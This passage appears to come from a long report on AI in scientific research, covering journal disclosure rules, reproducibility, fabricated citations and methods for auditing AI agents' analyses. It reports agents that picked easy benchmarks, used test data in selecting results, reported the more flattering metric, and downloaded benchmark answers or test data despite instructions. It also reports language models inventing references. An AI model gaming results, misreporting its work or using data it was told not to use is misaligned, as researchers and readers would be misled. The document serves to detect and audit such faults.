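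Journals can enforce a rule more easily when they can see a breach. *Science* requires authors to share their data, and *First Editorial of 2026* (Phelan, 2026) reports that 69 per cent of 2,680 papers checked from 2021 to 2024 had done so. An editor can notice a missing data file, but a paper without an AI statement looks the same whether or not its authors used AI. In *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024), the European Association of Science Editors (EASE) urges journals to monitor compliance and report on it regularly. But software that detects AI prose would not help with the microbiologist's code. An editor would do better to ask every author for the code and data than to draw conclusions from a missing statement.

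### A responsible human author

ICMJE says that chatbots should not be authors because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". COPE's *Authorship and AI tools* adds that a tool has no legal standing, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. He and Bu mention one exception, a Stanford conference called the Open Conference of AI Agents for Science, which requires papers to list an AI system as first author.

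A microbiologist who signs a paper without ever opening its code accepts a responsibility she cannot carry out, even if no chatbot is listed as an author. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) proposes standards that specify which person must verify each AI contribution. Nobody would have to check everything. In a large team, a statistician could answer for the code and a structural biologist for the predicted protein, as long as someone answered for every part.

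ICMJE already has a similar rule for data. When academics collaborate with people outside academia, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis, and editors may ask which authors did. An editor could also ask which author read the AI-written code and how that code handles blank values. An author meets the requirement if they can answer by pointing to the relevant line, without having to ask the chatbot.

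### Reproducibility when the model changes

In its guidance, Springer Nature asks for "tool versions, usage dates, prompts, and the extent of AI contribution". The *Checklist for Authors Using AI in Research and Manuscript Writing* from ISMPP, a society of medical publication professionals, also includes the version and dates of use, along with enough detail to make the work reproducible. Even with these details, a reader may be unable to repeat the work, because developers change and withdraw commercial models.

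Mo's article from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is a position paper, which argues for a view rather than reporting an experiment. It sets out three challenges: whether others can see what happened (observability), who is responsible (attribution), and whether others can verify the result (reproducibility). Mo argues that scientists normally learn how colleagues work through meetings, mentoring and questions, and that these methods fail when an agent works alone for days. Mo wants research software to record prompts, outputs and decisions automatically, and to link each conclusion to the data behind it. Automated checks would cover everything, people would inspect random samples and flagged items, and only high-stakes claims would get a full human review.

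Part of Mo's case for urgency is weak. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Mo assumes that people's capacity to check stays constant and calculates that the gap between the two could grow by a factor of 2⁸ to 2¹⁵ in five years. But the length of a task does not measure how much work agents will produce, and checking a long task may take less time than doing it. Readers can judge the proposals without this forecast.

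Suppose the microbiologist's commercial model is changed by its developer in March and withdrawn in June. She cannot recreate the log after June, but if she saved it, she can still provide much of the observability that Mo wants, which can help a checker find faults that are not visible in the finished paper.

She can still name herself as the person responsible, but attributing the work to a particular model is harder. If the developer kept the same name after the change, "used in March" could refer to either of two systems. Mo asks authors for the exact version and access date, which helps only if the developer labels its versions accurately.

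When an AI model is no longer available, whether others can reproduce a study that used it depends on what the model did. If it wrote code, anyone can run the saved code without the model. If it classified 10,000 patient records, others can compare the saved classifications with the records, but they cannot classify new records in the same way. If the paper claims that the model reads records as well as a doctor, nobody can test that claim without the model. Mo asks developers to keep stable versions available, though a journal has little power to enforce this, and asks authors to state what others cannot reproduce.

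Even an unchanged model can answer the same request differently each time. Mo recommends that researchers repeat such requests and report how much the results vary. If the microbiologist had asked for her code 20 times, 14 of the programs might have deleted the blanks and 6 might have counted them as zero. She would then have noticed that she was unknowingly making a decision about how to treat blanks.

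### Validation for the purpose

A tool can give the same wrong answer every time, so researchers also need to show that it works for the job. In *Responsible AI for Research*, Mussgnug, Leonelli and Vallor adopt the view of the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and her co-authors that what matters is reliability "for a particular purpose and in a particular context". One of their examples is AI that estimates poverty from satellite images and mobile phone records, partly to direct aid. In the few cases where aid programmes used these estimates, the estimates did not significantly outperform simpler methods that select people by category. Researchers could easily miss this if they tested how well the model estimated poverty but never compared it with the method it was supposed to replace.

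Journals say little about what counts as an adequate test. ICMJE tells authors to "carefully review and edit" what AI produces. GAMER, a nine-item checklist for reporting AI use in medical research, is more specific. According to Journal Metrics, authors might describe how people reviewed a sample of the outputs, and should explain how the tool may have affected the findings, including any known error rate for that kind of task.

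Laboratories have long calibrated instruments by comparing their readings with known values. A technician puts a 100-gram reference weight on a balance, reads 100.2 grams and corrects later measurements. A few weights are enough because the balance measures one quantity and its error changes smoothly. If it reads 0.2 grams too high at both 100 and 200 grams, it is very unlikely to be off by 40 grams at 150. The technician repeats the check from time to time in case the balance has drifted.

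Scientists can test a predictor in much the same way, because it does one job and they can measure some of the right answers. But they have to test the part of the answer that matters. Mo cites a 2025 analysis of 74 receptor proteins in which AlphaFold 3 predicted the overall shape accurately but often misplaced the molecule bound to the protein. The microbiologist is interested in the pocket where a drug binds, so she would learn little from a good score for overall shape.

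The comparison fails for a general-purpose language model. It does not measure a single quantity, and no set of reference tasks covers everything people ask it to do. Its errors do not change smoothly, since a small change in the wording of a prompt can produce a different answer. The developer may also replace the model between the test and the experiment without telling users.

Researchers can get some of the benefits of calibration by testing a model on one fixed task. Suppose a team wants a model to find which of 10,000 patient records mention a side effect. Doctors label 200 records chosen at random, and the model agrees with them on 190. Its accuracy on the whole set is then probably between 91 and 97 per cent. That estimate applies only to the same prompt, model version and kind of record, but the team can retest the model on the 200 records whenever the developer updates it.

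The team should also count missed side effects separately. If only ten of the 200 records mention one, a model that always answers "no" will also be right 190 times. An agent that chooses its own tasks is much harder to test this way, because the team does not know in advance which tasks to include.

As with the tumour network, how accurate the model needs to be depends on the consequences of a mistake. Mussgnug and colleagues explain that the philosopher Richard Rudner made this point about scientific hypotheses in general in 1953. Missing one side effect in 20 may be acceptable when the team is deciding which records to read first, but not when it is declaring a drug safe.

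### Access for critics

Authors may test a tool carefully and still overlook something an outsider would notice. Mussgnug and colleagues draw on the philosopher Helen Longino, who argued that scientific communities must be diverse and make room for criticism. Critics of AI-assisted research may need the prompts and logs as well as the data and code, but Mo notes that no major journal requires authors to submit such records.

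Critics also need enough computing power to use what they receive. Mussgnug and colleagues cite research that distinguishes a "Compute North", with public computing facilities suitable for developing AI, from a "Compute South", whose facilities are mostly suited to running it, and "Compute Deserts", which have neither. Even in rich countries, often only the most powerful companies and a few prestigious institutions can develop large models. Researchers can publish the intermediate results of computationally intensive steps so that critics can check later steps without repeating the earlier ones.

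Confidentiality rules can obstruct a reviewer too. ICMJE says that reviewers should not upload a manuscript to an AI system that cannot assure confidentiality unless the authors explicitly agree. A reviewer who pasted the microbiologist's manuscript into a public chatbot to repeat her request would break this rule. She could give permission when she submits the paper, or supply a small invented dataset with a few blanks, which would be enough to show how the code handles them.

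Mo acknowledges that demanding more records has drawbacks, since logs may contain sensitive data and the extra work could shut out research groups with little money. Governments have not decided what critics should receive. Mo points out that scientific papers fall outside the high-risk categories of the European Union's AI Act, which leaves the decision largely to journals and funders.

### Whether AI faces a double standard

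Peters pointed out in his reply to Koskinen that human colleagues' reasoning is also partly hidden, so these requirements may seem stricter for AI systems than for people. Mo agrees but thinks that readers have other grounds for relying on human reasoning. Scientists who give unreliable explanations lose their reputations, institutions can punish misconduct, and colleagues can ask further questions. An AI agent has no career to lose, and its answers to such questions may not reflect how it reached a result. Mo wants records of the work to substitute for these social pressures.

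This argument is less persuasive when a human author has checked the work, because that author can answer questions and still has a reputation to lose. It is much stronger for decisions that no author examined, such as the agent's choice of one analysis out of nine, which the microbiologist cannot explain because she never knew about it.

Social pressure has not made human research especially reliable either. Mo cites a 2015 finding that only 36 per cent of psychology studies replicated with statistically significant results. This supports better record-keeping for human research as much as for AI.

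A claim's origin should not matter when the public evidence is enough to establish the claim. Mo borrows the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how scientists discover an idea and how they justify it. The chemist August Kekulé said he discovered the structure of benzene in a dream, and other chemists could test the structure without access to the dream. Mathematicians collaborating with Google DeepMind used a neural network to find patterns that suggested conjectures about knots, and then proved theorems. The proofs would have been just as good if a person had spotted the patterns.

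Other findings depend on choices that the published evidence does not reveal, such as which analyses a team tried and abandoned. Scientists should report those choices whether a person or an agent made them. An agent's choices are easier to check because a log can record them, while a colleague may not remember every analysis she tried. Reviewers can also ask an agent the same question 20 times without it remembering its earlier answers, which they cannot do with a colleague. An editor who asks for an agent's log is holding it to the same standard as a person, with better evidence for judging whether it met that standard.

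## Checking citations and literature summaries

A reference list is easier to check than AI-written code or an agent's log, because most cited works are available elsewhere, while a reviewer has to get the code or log from the authors. The reader should check first whether each cited work exists, then whether it says what the paper claims, then whether it is sound and hasn't been retracted or refuted, and finally whether the paper omits relevant work. This order saves effort because the reader doesn't have to assess the methods of a study that turns out not to exist. Researchers can check an AI assistant's literature summary in the same way before relying on it.

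The table shows how software and people could divide the work for a paper with 60 references. The times are rough estimates.

| Check | Work for software | Work for a person | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work exists | Search for all 60 titles and compare the details | Look up the few that do not match; no special knowledge needed | Minutes, plus about 5 minutes per mismatch |
| It supports the claim | Find the likely passage | Compare the passage with the claim, usually with knowledge of the field | 10 to 30 minutes per claim |
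| It still stands | Look for retractions and corrections | Read any notice or public criticism | Minutes |
| It is sound | Very little | Judge the methods and any conflicting results, with knowledge of the field | An hour or more per study |
| Nothing important is missing | Run searches and remove duplicates | Choose the search terms and judge relevance, with knowledge of the field | Half a day or more |

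### Whether the cited work exists

A fabricated reference describes a publication that does not exist. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, came across a reference whose title resembled the title of a preprint he had posted in 2021. According to Nature (2026), the reference gave the wrong journal, and its DOI, the permanent code that identifies a publication, did not lead to his preprint.

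Such references can get into a paper even when the authors start from real sources. In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain. Its authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed numbers, which identify papers in a biomedical database, into formatted references. Most of the dozen or so references in the paper matched nothing in public databases, according to *谁的锅？因为虚假引用，他们的文章被知名期刊撤了* (2026), a Chinese news report. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, told CBS News that an AI app he was using to polish a paper inserted a fake citation, which peer reviewers missed and an editor later caught (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*). Authors should therefore check their reference list again after the last AI edit.

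Software can search for every cited title in several databases and compare the authors, journal, year and DOI. A reference can have a matching title and still be wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, found a reference with a real title and the correct venue but entirely the wrong authors.

A missing match does not prove fabrication. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The first search left 4.9 per cent unmatched, often because the source was not academic or the software had misread the title. Further cleaning and searching reduced this to 1.54 per cent. In a typical list of 60 references, that would be about three unmatched references at first and one afterwards. A person has to look these up, and can ask the citing paper's authors for a copy of any work that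 remains missing. In the computing education audit, a conservative manual check of 464 candidates confirmed only 30 fabrications.

The person should also find the work itself, or at least its page at the publisher or archive. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference if Google Scholar showed that several papers cited the same title. This test is reasonable for an obscure book, but a fabricated reference would also pass if several authors had copied it from each other.

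### How often fabricated references reach print

Topaz and colleagues measured citation fabrication in a research letter, *Fabricated citations* (*The Lancet*, May 2026). They audited 2,471,758 papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a public archive, covering January 2023 to 18 February 2026. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that these papers contained 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million had a PubMed number and could be checked.

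CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes software that retrieved the record for each reference's identifying number and compared it with the details in the citing paper. The software filtered out harmless mismatches, such as abbreviated titles, and searched four databases for the rest. The team classed a reference as fabricated if none of the databases had it, and as an ordinary error if the work existed under a different number.

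An analysis found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the share of papers with at least one: one in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In one surgical paper, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated, all tailored to the paper's narrow topic and attributed to real urologists.

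At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of the papers with fake references, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. They had retracted or corrected the other 1.6 per cent, but never because of the fake references, Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*. The affected papers included 28 clinical trials and 79 systematic reviews, which doctors may use to write treatment guidelines.

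The team estimated the software's precision at 91 per cent, so roughly one flagged reference in eleven was probably not a fabrication. They did not measure how many fabrications it missed. There may be many, because an invented paper has no PubMed number and the audit excluded references without one. Zhao and colleagues instead took the share of unmatched references before language models became common as the normal error rate, and attributed the later excess to AI. By August 2025 this excess was 0.27 per cent of references in their PubMed Central sample. The *Lancet* audit's rate for late 2025, 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, equals about 0.013 per cent of the references it could check, roughly 20 times lower. Zhao and colleagues' method cannot identify individual fake references, and some of the excess may have other causes, but the gap suggests that the *Lancet* figures are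 far too low.

Neither study shows directly how each reference got into its paper. Besides careless use of AI, Topaz and colleagues mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which sell manuscripts to authors. The link to AI is still fairly strong, because Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose wording suggested AI-assisted writing.

Fabricated references also appear outside medicine. Topaz's team later audited 500,000 papers in the physical sciences, engineering and computing. *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (Business News This Week, 2026) reports that one paper in 435 from early 2026 contained a fabricated reference, up from one in 1,600 in 2023. Peer review catches few of these references. When Zhao and colleagues traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85.3 per cent of the hallucinated references remained.

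Newer models may invent fewer citations. In a 2023 test, 55 per cent of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake. When Queen and Zou repeated the test in *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), two recent models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely invented any. But in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz's team asked 26 models to supply references for biomedical passages. The models fabricated 55 per cent of them, according to Business News This Week.

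The models tested may explain some of this difference, but the tasks differed too. A model writing its own review can choose works it has good information about, while one that must supply a reference for someone else's sentence has less choice. Consistent with this, *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026), a small study of 36 AI-written documents, found more invalid references when the prompt set stricter citation requirements. Topaz also points out that researchers still use older models, according to UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*. Editors usually cannot tell which model a manuscript's authors used, so better models are not yet a reason to skip the check.

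### Why a random sample is not enough

A busy reviewer might check ten references at random. Suppose a paper has 60 references and three are fabricated. The reviewer misses all three only if they are among the 50 unchecked references. The chance is 50/60 for the first, then 49/59 for the second and 48/58 for the third, so the probability of missing them all is:

(50 × 49 × 48) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.57

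The reviewer will therefore find nothing wrong about 57 per cent of the time. Checking 20 references reduces this to 29 per cent, and checking 38 brings it below 5 per cent. Fabrications are harder to catch in most affected papers than in this one, because 91 per cent of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit had only one or two. If one reference in 60 is fabricated, a reviewer who checks ten will miss it 83 per cent of the time.

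Software can search for all 60 titles in minutes, so authors and journals should check that every reference exists and save sampling for checks that take more work. The *Science* journals told the news site STAT that they already use automated tools to check references, and Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Mehr Fake-Quellen in Fachartikeln* says that many publishers now have such software. But Michal Wojcik, a researcher who flagged about 2,100 articles with reference problems in a year, told The Beiruter in *AI-generated research is testing the credibility of science* that publishers still fail to use the tools they have.

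### Whether the source supports the claim

A real source may still not support the sentence that cites it. Suppose the microbiologist's assistant writes that her mutation "is common in hospital infections" and cites a real survey of hospital bacteria, but the survey found the mutation in only 4 of 200 samples. The title, authors and DOI are all correct, so software that catches fabricated references would not flag the citation. The reader has to open the survey, find the result and compare it with the claim. The reader should also check what the researchers studied, how large the effect was and how certain they were. If the survey repeats a figure from an earlier paper, the reader should go back to that paper.

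Some mismatches are obvious to anyone who checks. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* describes a retracted study of China's space industry whose references included a Chinese government policy document on eye health. *Scientific Reports* retracted a paper on detecting fake news partly because many of its references were irrelevant or wrongly cited. A model's more typical errors are probably harder to spot, such as changing "may reduce" to "reduces" or applying a result in mice to patients.

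AI tools that search the web, including "deep research" tools that run many searches and then write a cited report, should fabricate fewer references because they start from real pages, but they can still misread those pages. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test with 950 opening questions on law, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-up questions. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated, or gave plausible but false information, in about 30 per cent of cases with web search and around 60 per cent without it. GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search had a hallucination rate of 38.2 per cent.

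Web search clearly helped, but these figures count hallucinations in general, averaged over four subjects, so they do not show how often a real source failed to support its sentence. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. In Queen and Zou's retests, fabricated citations had largely disappeared, but false answers about specialised subjects had only become less common. Researchers who use the newest tools may therefore find that nearly all their references exist, but they still have to read them to check that they support the text.

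Changing the prompt may only replace one kind of error with another. The documents that Davis and Mahmoud generated without strict citation rules had fewer invalid references but more unsupported claims.

Software can speed up citation checking by finding the relevant passage in the source. If a language model suggests a passage, the reader should confirm that the words appear in the source and read the surrounding text, because a quotation can leave out a sentence that qualifies it.

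Checking all 60 references this way at 20 minutes each would take 20 hours. The reader should instead check every claim that, if false, would put the paper's method or conclusion in doubt. The microbiologist's choice of antibiotic dose meets that test, but a general remark that resistance is a growing problem does not. If 12 claims meet it, checking them takes four hours. A fabricated reference is a reason to check more claims, since it shows that nobody had checked the whole list.

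### Whether the source is sound and still stands

A study can be cited accurately and still be wrong. Checking for a retraction is easy, because the Retraction Watch Database is public and software can search it for the DOIs in a reference list. But journals retract papers slowly, after an average of almost 2.4 years according to UA.News' *National Academies call for faster research corrections and retractions*. Less than 0.22 per cent of the papers from any one year are retracted, so the absence of a notice is weak evidence that a recent study is sound.

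Readers can also look for criticism on PubPeer, a website where researchers comment on published papers. Commenters flagged five references that apparently did not exist in a November 2025 *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* article that criticised PubPeer as open to misuse. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) reports that the journal had not updated the article a year later.

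Someone who knows the field has to judge the methods of the most important studies and find out whether others have obtained the same results. The microbiologist would want to know how a cited experiment treated cultures that did not grow, because she nearly made a mistake with such cultures herself. An AI summary can make this harder by giving a pilot study and a large trial one sentence each, in the same confident tone.

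### What the authors left out

Checking the listed sources cannot reveal that others are missing. Suppose an assistant gives the microbiologist a summary of 40 papers on her mutation. All 40 exist, used good methods and support the claims they are cited for. But the summary leaves out two experiments in which the mutation gave no protection, perhaps because she had asked for "evidence that the mutation protects bacteria".

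AI tools may also favour well-known authors. Zhao and colleagues found that in papers with unmatched references, the real references leaned towards more productive and more cited researchers than the references in similar papers did. The evidence is only suggestive, because nobody knows which of those real references came from a model. If the pattern holds, a contrary result from a new or little-known group is more likely to be left out.

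To find omissions, someone has to search independently, preferably before reading the AI's list. They should choose their own search terms, including older names for the same protein, and look specifically for results that contradict the claim. They can also start from two or three central papers and check both the works these papers cite and the later works that cite them.

The overlap between the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many relevant papers both searches missed. Suppose the independent search finds 30 relevant papers, and 20 of them are among the assistant's 40. The assistant found two-thirds of the papers in the independent search. If it also found two-thirds of all the relevant papers, there are about 60 in total (40 ÷ 2/3). The two searches together found 50, so they missed about ten.

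Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, and the method depends on the two searches being independent. If both are more likely to find famous papers, their results will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Two searches that return the same 40 papers give an estimate of 40, however many others exist.

A specialist may be able to name a missing experiment in five minutes, so an editor with little time could ask one reviewer directly what is missing. Asking a second AI system instead is a poor substitute, since AI reviewers are also weak at noticing omissions. Authors can help the human reviewer by reporting the databases, search terms and dates they used, along with the prompt they gave the assistant. A reviewer who saw the microbiologist's prompt would know to look for experiments in which the mutation gave no protection.

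## Auditing an analysis that an AI system ran

A reader who suspects that a literature summary omits papers can repeat the search. Analyses that an AI research agent ran and discarded are harder to recover, because nobody outside the project saw them. For example, the microbiologist's agent ran nine analyses, and eight of them can be found only in its log.

A thorough audit of an AI agent's analysis has to start before the agent does. The researcher first fixes the question and stores the test data where the agent can't access it, then keeps a complete log while the agent works. Afterwards, someone reruns the code on the original data, compares what the agent ran with what the paper reports, and varies the main analytic choices to see whether the result holds. An auditor who arrives once the paper is finished can still rerun the code, but without a log can't tell how many other analyses the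 agent ran.

### Four faults that a finished paper can hide

The most detailed study of these faults is *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University. The team tested two open-source agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can take a machine-learning project from an idea to a written paper. Any well-known dataset may have been in a language model's training data, so the team invented a task in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects rows of coloured shapes. A rule might require exactly three triangles, a red symbol in fourth place and an even number of squares. The agents had to build programs that learn such a rule from labelled examples, then write up the results. Because the team controlled the rules and the data, it could design a separate test for each fault.

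The first trap concerned benchmarks, the datasets on which researchers compare methods. The team offered the agent 20 of them at five levels of difficulty, under random names and in random order, and asked it to choose four. Each name came with an invented "best previous score", which was higher for the easier datasets. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4 per cent of its 945 selections. The figure was similar (79.6 per cent) when the team removed the scores, so it was not favouring easy datasets. The results for The AI Scientist v2 were more worrying. The share of its choices that came from the easiest level rose from 18.0 per cent without the scores, about what chance would give, to 47.1 per cent with them.

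The team gave some items the wrong label to catch data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the training or selection of a model. Neither agent knew about the wrong labels. Suppose a test set has 10,000 items and 2,000 of the labels are wrong. A program that has learned the true rule perfectly will disagree with all 2,000 and score 80 per cent. A score well above 80 per cent suggests that the program has used the test labels.

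One of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs exceeded the ceiling, as did five of The AI Scientist v2's 20, three of them with scores of 100 per cent. When the team read the code, it found no sign that the agents had looked at the test labels. The agents had tested their programs on a small part of the data or on new data they had generated, and the papers often failed to mention this. Scores above the ceiling signalled a problem, but someone had to read the code to identify it. The ceiling also failed to catch another Agent Laboratory run that used invented data, because it scored 66 per cent, below its ceiling of 70.

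In the third trap, the agents had two equally reasonable measures of success. One gives a correct answer a point for each different shape in the row, and the other gives a point for each different colour. For example, a program that gets a four-shape row right and a one-shape row wrong scores 4/5 on the shape measure. The team mislabelled some test items so that one measure came out lower than the other, to see whether the agents would report only the higher score.

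When the prompt listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less flattering. When the colour measure came first, Agent Laboratory reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 ignored both measures in 16 of its 40 runs and reported something else, such as the training loss. Luo and colleagues found no clear evidence of deliberate gaming, but the result is still a problem for readers because the number in the paper depended on the order of two items in a prompt.

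The last trap tested for selection after the fact. Machine-learning researchers normally compare candidate models on separate validation data and use the test data once, at the end. For each of 20 projects, the team ranked five candidate studies from best to worst. In the original version, the best candidate led on training, validation and test data. The team then reversed only the test scores, so that the best candidate had the worst test score. An agent that followed the normal practice would have made the same choices in both versions.

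| Candidate the agent chose to report | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 trials. The AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing the worst candidate to choosing it about half the time. This happened because both systems use a language model to score the candidates, and the developers had left the test results in the model's input.

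The evidence covers only two agents and one toy task, and both agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier. A better model might stop taking the first four items on a list, but it would not by itself remove the selection bias, because any model that receives the test scores can use them when selecting.

### Evidence from newer agents

SciIntegrity-Bench, a 2026 test by Zonglin Yang and colleagues, puts AI systems in situations designed so that finishing the task conflicts with research integrity. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 79 of the benchmark's 231 runs (34.2 per cent) ended in a failure or a flawed output. The benchmark's designers deliberately chose hard cases, so the figure does not show how often ordinary studies go wrong. It does suggest that newer systems still produce a plausible result when they should stop and report a problem.

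*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence of real leakage. The researchers built a research agent at Stanford and compared it with several others. They had to drop the agent Kosmos from the comparison on one task, predicting how mutations change what a protein does, because it had fetched the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet. They then found that an earlier run of their own agent had also downloaded test data, although they had told it not to.

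This is consistent with Luo's result. Luo's team made up the data, so the agents had no answers to find online. If a researcher gives an agent web access and a well-known dataset, the agent may download the answers, a risk that the coloured shapes in Luo's study could not reveal.

### Why the best of twenty runs looks better than it is

Choosing by test score inflates a result even when every candidate is equally good. Suppose an agent builds 20 models, each of which would be right 70 per cent of the time in the long run, and tests each on 1,000 items. Luck moves the individual scores up and down by a typical amount called the standard error:

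√(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0145, or 1.45 percentage points

If the runs are independent, the highest of 20 such scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The best run is therefore expected to score about 72.7 per cent (70 + 1.87 × 1.45), even though all the models are equally good. The expected best score is about 71.7 per cent with five runs and about 73.6 per cent with 100.

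A reviewer who counts 20 runs in the log would expect a score like 72.7 per cent from luck alone, but would probably take it for a real improvement on an older method that scores 70 if they believed the agent had run only once. The simplest remedy is to test the winner once on 1,000 new items, where its expected score falls back to 70 per cent. The calculation gives a rough upper figure for equally good models, because real runs are seldom fully independent and the inflation is smaller when models fail on the same items.

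### Fixing the question and the test data

Before the agent starts, the microbiologist should write down what she will compare and how. For example, she might plan to compare average density in the two groups at one stated dose, count a blank as zero because nothing grew, and treat any other analysis as exploratory. She should date the plan and save it where the agent cannot edit it.

A vague plan also makes the code harder to audit later. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) asked AI auditors to check programs written for SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems. The auditors had the written description and the code, but no tests. In one version of the experiment, models from two families missed 7 of the 81 defective programs in all 16 readings; in another version, they missed 19. People who examined the missed programs judged that most of them (4 of the 7 and 13 of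 the 19) had descriptions that did not settle what the code should have done. Some of the missed programs may have been correct, since experts have found SciCode tests that reject correct solutions. An auditor can call deleting blanks an error only if something outside the code establishes what a blank means.

Test data need access controls as well as an instruction to the agent not to use them. After discovering the download, Queen and colleagues blocked the relevant web addresses and isolated the agent more strictly from other files. More simply, the microbiologist could keep 60 of her 240 strains, with both groups represented, in a folder the agent cannot access. The agent can then try any analysis on the other 180. When it has settled on one finding and one analysis, she runs that analysis on the 60. This reduces her statistical power somewhat, and a small difference might not show up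 in so few strains. If she cannot spare them, she can run a new experiment after the agent has finished, which is slower but harder to contaminate.

### What a usable log holds

A usable log contains all of the agent's inputs and steps, including the steps it abandoned. A summary that the agent writes afterwards can't replace an automatic record, because it may leave out the same runs as the paper.

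| What the log should hold | What an auditor can find out from it |
|---|---|
| Every prompt, attached file and human correction, with dates | Whether an idea came from the agent or from someone who gave it to the agent |
| Web pages, papers and datasets that the agent retrieved | Whether it had access to the answers |
| The model's version and settings | Which system did the work |
| Each command, with a copy of the code and data as they stood then | How the agent treated the blanks in each version |
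| The result of every run, including failed and abandoned ones | Whether the reported result is one of one or one of nine |
| The point at which the agent chose what to report | Whether it already had the test scores |

A dispute in September 2026 shows why the inputs to an AI system's analysis matter, though researchers tend to think of outputs first. Reuters reported that Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to the New York Times, a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

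Both statements could be true, and how much credit the model deserves depends on what it had received, and when. If the group's findings were in a prompt or an attached file, a dated record of the inputs would show them, and anyone could compare them with what Claude produced. If the findings reached the model through its training data, the project's log would not show them, and only the developer could check. Even a complete log therefore cannot prove that an agent came up with an idea unaided.

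Human corrections belong in the same record. The Stanford geneticist's message pointing Kosmos to the column it had ignored contributed to the finding, and a log of only the agent's commands would make the agent look more capable than it was.

Many logs also contain the model's written reasons for each step. An auditor can use these as leads, but they may not reflect what produced the model's answer, so the commands and their results are better evidence. For instance, in the Agent Laboratory run that used invented data, the reason recorded in the log was faster training or prototyping. Whether or not that was the true reason, the code showed what data the agent had used.

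### Rerunning the code and comparing it with the paper

Someone other than the agent should now run the final code on a clean computer with the original data file. The original file matters because the agent may have saved a "cleaned" copy. If the microbiologist reran her analysis on a copy from which the assistant's code had deleted the blanks, she would get the same wrong result.

The rerun often stops early because something is missing. Agents4Science, the Stanford conference that requires AI first authors, posted an audit of the code for a submission about whether AI reviewers would accept fake papers written by AI. The *Code Audit Report* judged it "unlikely" that the code could reproduce the paper's results. The paper described checking its AI reviewers against submissions to a real conference, but the code included neither those data nor the steps of the check. An outsider therefore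 had no way to confirm the results, though nothing in the audit shows that they were false.

When the code does run, the auditor compares it with the paper. *FabScore* (Zhao, Ng and colleagues, 2026) counts it as fabrication when a paper describes a method that the code does not carry out, or reports results that differ from those the code produces, whether or not anyone intended to deceive. Such mismatches were common in early agents. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of the first AI Scientist, in which coding errors caused five of twelve proposed experiments to fail and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained incorrect or invented numbers.

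Some comparisons take only minutes, such as tracking the number of rows through the analysis. The microbiologist's manuscript says that she tested 240 strains. If her code deletes rows with blank values, it removes the 72 strains that died, and the final table has 168 rows. An auditor can notice that 72 strains are missing, and ask why, without understanding the statistics.

The auditor should also count the runs in the log and find the one that became the paper's main result. If there were nine runs, the paper should report that number and include the other eight results, at least in a supplement. Then the auditor can check when the agent first opened the test data. Choices the agent made after that point deserve more suspicion than earlier ones.

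### How much the logs help

Luo and colleagues measured how much the logs and code help an auditor. For each of the four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. Some faults, such as the easy benchmarks, occurred naturally. Others were too rare, so the team planted them, for example by changing the code so that the training data included the test data and altering the log to match. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

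| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Clean projects wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misuse of measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
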